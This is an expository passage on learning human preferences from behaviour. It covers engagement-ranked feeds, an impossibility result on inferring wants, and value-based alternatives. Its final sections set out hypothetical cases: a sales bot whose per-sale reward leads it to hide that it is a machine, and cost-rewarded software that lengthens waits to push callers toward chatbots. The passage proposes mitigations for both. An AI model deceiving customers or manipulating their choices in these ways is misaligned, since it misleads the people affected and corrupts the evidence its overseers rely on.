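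The following invented numbers show how the model works. Each video costs a viewer one unit of time. The first five are worth two units each to her and the rest are worth nothing, so she would ideally stop after five, with a gain of 5. But each video has some chance of pulling her straight into the next:

| Chance that a video pulls her into the next | Average videos watched | Her net gain |
|---|---|---|
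| 0% | 5 | +5 |
| 50% | 6 | +4 |
| 90% | 14 | −4 |

A platform that takes viewing time as a sign of satisfaction would count the last row as its greatest success. But a visit in that case leaves the user worse off, so her reflective side would decide to stay away, and the platform would lose its heaviest user without warning. Kleinberg and colleagues assume the platform wants only to make its users happy, so the harm comes from misreading behaviour rather than from greed.

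Social media provides data on the gap between what people say they want and what they engage with. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared the posts Twitter's algorithm selected for 806 users in February 2023 with the latest posts from accounts they followed. The algorithm ranked posts by predicted engagement, such as replies and time spent. Users said they wanted the algorithm's political posts less than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18 standard deviations, but across all posts they slightly preferred the algorithm's selection, by 0.06 standard deviations. Engagement was therefore a poor guide to which political posts users wanted, but a weak and still useful guide overall.

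Milli and colleagues also re-ranked the posts by what users said they wanted to see. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer posts from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. Following people's stated wishes can give them a calmer feed with fewer posts that challenge their views.

More recent evidence suggests that the kind of behaviour matters. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 US users of X (formerly Twitter). Posts from accounts that users followed tended to express the users' stated values (an average correlation of 0.30), but the values that the algorithm promoted tended to conflict with them (−0.15). The mismatch was mostly among Democrats, and a replication found a slight match for Republicans. Liking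 and reposting matched users' stated values fairly well, but replying matched them much less, perhaps because people reply to argue.

Following an account and replying to a post both reveal preferences in the broad sense, but only following resembles a considered decision. An assistant should likewise give more weight to a user's choice of the machine if they compared the waiting times first than if they just tapped the first button on the screen.

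### What behaviour alone can't show

That advice assumes that someone can tell a considered choice from a slip. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone is never enough to tell them apart. They model a person as a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all her biases and errors. An observer sees only the actions that the two produce together.

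A user who always picks the machine may want the machine and choose well, may want a human and reliably choose the opposite of what she wants, or may have no preference and pick the machine out of habit. All three explanations predict every action she will ever take, so further observation can't rule any of them out. The proof is that for any behaviour, one can define a planner that produces it whatever the person wants.

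Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when several fit the evidence, doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Reversing both the wants and the planner adds only a couple of minus signs to the program, so "wants a human and always chooses wrongly" is about as simple as "wants the machine and always chooses rightly". They also argue, without a full proof, that the sensible account of a real person is more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to describe in detail when and how she errs.

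This problem is more fundamental than the one in the 8-of-10 example, where one more choice could distinguish the two explanations because both assumed that the user tries to get what she wants and mostly succeeds. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and conclude that a system can't learn what people want from their behaviour without some of them. They don't regard this as hopeless, since people judge each other's wants and mistakes every day and often agree.

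Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest one such assumption, that people use limited time and attention sensibly. A system built on it would expect more errors in hurried decisions and give more weight to slow ones. Asking the user also requires an assumption, because answering a question is behaviour too. The assumption is then about how honestly and accurately she answers, rather than how well she chooses. It is easier to defend for "would you mind a machine?" than for "how much would you pay for a person?", where hypothetical bias is a known problem.

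### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that even with better inference, developers would be wrong to aim at preferences, because people construct them from more basic reasons and values. Suppose a user asks for a human agent when she handles her elderly father's bank account, because she thinks he deserves patience. A record that she values a human agent at $3 omits that reason, so the assistant can't use it to decide what to do when the machine is patient and the human is brusque.

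They add that some preferences don't exist yet. A person may be unable to rank two options that are good in very different ways, and a system that assigns each a number will produce a ranking she doesn't have. Preferences also change with time and setting, so it is unclear whether the system should serve the earlier or later ones. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) similarly criticizes training methods for treating people's preferences as uniform and fixed.

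Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead want developers to align each system with standards that suit its role and that everyone affected has negotiated. A good assistant, for instance, would admit when it is unsure what its user wants, leave hard choices to her, and avoid manipulating her. They note that ratings often reflect such standards already, since raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they like it.

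The same paper offers good replies for defenders of preference learning. It accepts that learning a reward works in narrow settings where people are willing to trade one value against another, such as buying groceries or planning travel. Choosing whether to queue for a person or use a chatbot about a late parcel looks similar. The paper also grants that systems could aim at informed preferences, meaning what a person would want if she knew more. This accounts for mistakes, but not for cases where her values change without her becoming better informed.

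Standards don't remove the need for evidence about preferences. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge, an assistant has to find out what its user values in order to respect it. To negotiate the standards, people would also have to say what they want from AI systems, which raises the same difficulties as surveys and votes.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, agree that pooled preferences are the wrong target but don't want to leave everything to negotiation. They propose a fixed minimum of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, with room for different values above it. Such a minimum would matter if the companies that use sales bots had more influence over the standards than the customers who answer the calls.

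In customer service, how long to wait for a person is a matter of preference, and the user's informed choices and specific requests are the best evidence of it. A standard, rather than what a system learns from users' choices, should determine whether a machine may pass as a person, because concealment can distort those choices.

### A reward for leaving customers uninformed

Suppose a developer trains a sales bot by giving it one point for every loan it sells, and lets it vary how it opens a call. Using the invented figures from the discussion of disclosure rules, 1,000 calls earn 50 points if customers don't know that the caller is a machine and 10 if they do. Training strengthens whatever earns more points, so it will favour openings that leave customers uninformed, even if nobody tells the bot to deceive and the bot has no wish to.

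When a sales bot hides that it is a machine, its sales distort what the company learns about customers. If the company's records list 50 customers as having "accepted a machine", inverse reinforcement learning will infer that they don't mind machines, although they never knowingly made that choice. The better the bot conceals what it is, the stronger this false evidence becomes, and the company may cite it as a reason to drop its human staff. To avoid the error, the company has to record whether each customer believed the caller was a person or a machine.

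A legal duty to disclose reduces the problem but doesn't remove the incentive. A bot that must announce itself can still earn more points if customers miss or forget the announcement, or if it hesitates like a person, as the freight platform's bot was scripted to do. A developer can prevent training from changing the announcement's wording and timing, and can ask a sample of customers afterwards whether they think they spoke to a person or a machine.

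The developer can also award points only for sales to customers who knew they were dealing with a machine. Concealment then earns nothing, and disclosure earns 10 points. The bot would gain by persuading informed customers, perhaps with accurate figures about its performance, though it could also gain by exaggerating them. A sale would still not prove that the loan was good for the buyer, so the score should also take account of cancellations and missed repayments.

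Armstrong and Mindermann suggest a more general test, under which an AI may be manipulating someone if it pushes her into situations where she does a poor job of getting what she wants. A bot that hides its identity on a call does this to customers who would mind talking to a machine. Applying the test requires some knowledge of what customers want, which has to come from a source the bot doesn't control, such as a survey or the choices of informed customers.

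Full disclosure doesn't prevent every distortion of this kind. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a system judged only by whether it satisfies expressed preferences may succeed by changing what people want. For example, software that controlled both a company's chatbot and its telephone queue, and was rewarded for cutting costs, could lengthen the wait for a person until most callers gave up asking for one. The record would then appear to show a growing preference for machines, but a user who chose the machine in 8 contacts out of 10 might be responding to the longer wait.
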